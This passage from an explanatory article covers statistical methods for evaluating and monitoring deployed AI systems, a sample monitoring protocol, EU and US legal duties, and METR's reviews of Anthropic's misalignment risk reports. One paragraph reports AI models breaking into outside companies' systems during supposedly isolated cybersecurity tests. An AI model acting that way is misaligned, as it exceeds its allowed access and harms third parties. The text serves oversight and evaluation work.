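BranchCert's guarantee covers only the fixed tasks, so it doesn't solve the problem of reusing a test. To see whether the improvements carried over to new problems, Wang and colleagues tested the first and last prompts of each series on 500 new mathematics problems. The last prompts were more accurate by 4.9 points on average, but one series gained 13.8 points and the other five averaged about 3. The improvements carried over, though only seven revisions in the whole experiment had passed.

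### Querying only the models still in doubt

Often the company only needs to know whether a candidate is among the best few models, so a full ranking would be wasteful. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) presents PACE, a method that either finds the top K models or decides whether a particular model is among them.

To find the top five of 15 models, PACE starts with all 3,003 possible sets of five and keeps an e-process score against each. It eliminates a set when its score reaches 20 and stops when one set is left. The threshold doesn't need to be multiplied by 3,003 to allow for the number of tests, because PACE can only give a wrong answer if it eliminates the true top five, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the company's twenty metrics, because all twenty claims can be true at once and a mistake about any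 of them is a false alarm.

PACE also reduces the work by choosing which models answer each question. It compares its current best guess with the sets it hasn't yet eliminated and skips any model that they all include or all exclude. Occasionally it has every model answer, in case an early estimate was wrong. Comparing models' scores on the same question removes much of the random variation, because the models share that question's difficulty. In a simulation where 12 models answered every question, making their results strongly correlated cut the average number of questions from 2,138 to 480.

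On six public benchmarks with 15 models, selective querying needed 36–38% fewer model answers to find the top five than Khosravi and Huo's ranking method, which also stops querying models once their place is settled. It needed 46–68% fewer to decide whether a particular model belonged in the top group. This second task can be much easier because a near-tie for fifth place doesn't matter if the model being checked is clearly first.

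PACE's guarantee, unlike BranchCert's, extends to new questions, but only if the test questions are independent random draws from the same population. PACE may also never finish. Kuang and Xia prove that if a candidate is exactly at the cutoff, any method with this kind of 5% guarantee has at least a 90% chance of running forever. A company with a release date therefore needs a rule for undecided results, such as keeping the current version.

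### A written protocol

The company should put the choices behind all these methods in a dated protocol before grading begins. It might contain the following.

| Item | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Population | All completed customer conversations, with equal weight for each; a random sample of 200 a week; the definition of a serious error |
| Prior | Beta(2, 98), with results also reported under a sceptical and a confident prior |
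| Look schedule | Every Monday, using all grades for the current version |
| Alarm levels | Restrict use when the probability of a breach passes 10%; tell customers that the assistant has broken its limit when the e-process score reaches 20 |
| New version | Any change to the model, system prompt, tools, safety filter or reasoning setting; after a change of model, the old grades count as about 70 conversations |
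| Log | Every batch sent for grading and every candidate tested, with the date, system version and grader version, including abandoned runs |

The first alarm is meant to limit expected losses and will often turn out to be needless. The second supports a public statement, so it must rarely be wrong, even if the company's prior is bad. The protocol should also name the person who must act on an alarm and set a deadline for doing so.

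*Test Before You Deploy* recommends similar rules for companies that rent a model. Each company sets a requirement for each kind of risk and holds back an update that fails any of them. For an assistant that writes code, the paper suggests a pass rate above 95% for database code and no security violations. The paper says these thresholds have no statistical basis. Its trial ran 25 prompts three to five times each. Even if 125 runs produced no failures, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence limit of 2.4% on the failure rate, and repeated runs of one prompt provide less evidence than runs of different prompts.

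The log is the easiest part to neglect. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that it had wrongly believed were cut off from the internet. It had found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. It could run that scan only because it had kept the transcripts, but the first search shows that keeping records isn't enough without a complete list of them.

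### Legal duties in the EU and the US

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in certain medical devices, to monitor them after release. An ordinary customer-service assistant would usually be exempt. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, under a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Providers must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the incident's cause.

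These duties are only partly in effect. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also dropped plans for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

The postponement doesn't mention Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that they have applied to AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026. That conclusion is open to dispute, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Even if it is correct, the two articles have little practical force yet, because the monitoring is supposed to check compliance with requirements that haven't taken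 effect.

The definition of a new version also has legal consequences under the amended Act. High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly.

In the US, the FDA can agree with makers of AI medical devices in advance on how updates will be tested. It finalised guidance on these agreements, called *predetermined change control plans*, in December 2024. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what results would be acceptable, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Plans are optional, but a significant change outside an authorised plan generally needs a new application.

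The EU rules mainly require providers to look for problems and report them, while an FDA plan specifies how a manufacturer will test the next version. A company could sensibly do both. Neither prescribes a general error rate, sample size or alarm level, so companies have to choose and defend their own.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders sometimes re-examine a developer's claim after the date it applies to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. In one section, the company argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend) was low. It supports this with a series of claims, including that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as a sudden change in capabilities or behaviour as models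 get larger.

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

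How long the low estimate stays valid depends on the reason for it. Strong evidence about safeguards might carry over to the next model if the safeguards stayed the same. Evidence that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe becomes less useful as capabilities grow. Anthropic released another model, Opus 5, after the July coverage date. On METR's reasoning, each more capable model needs a new assessment even if no incident has occurred.

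The researchers describe the review as relatively lightweight, and it used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions when Anthropic checked it before publication.

METR had much more access for two November reports on AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The evidence is hard for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also acknowledged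 that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Reviewers can update their conclusions openly, as METR (2026) did for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic was still revising the report when METR reviewed it in May. METR published both its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix describing the differences.
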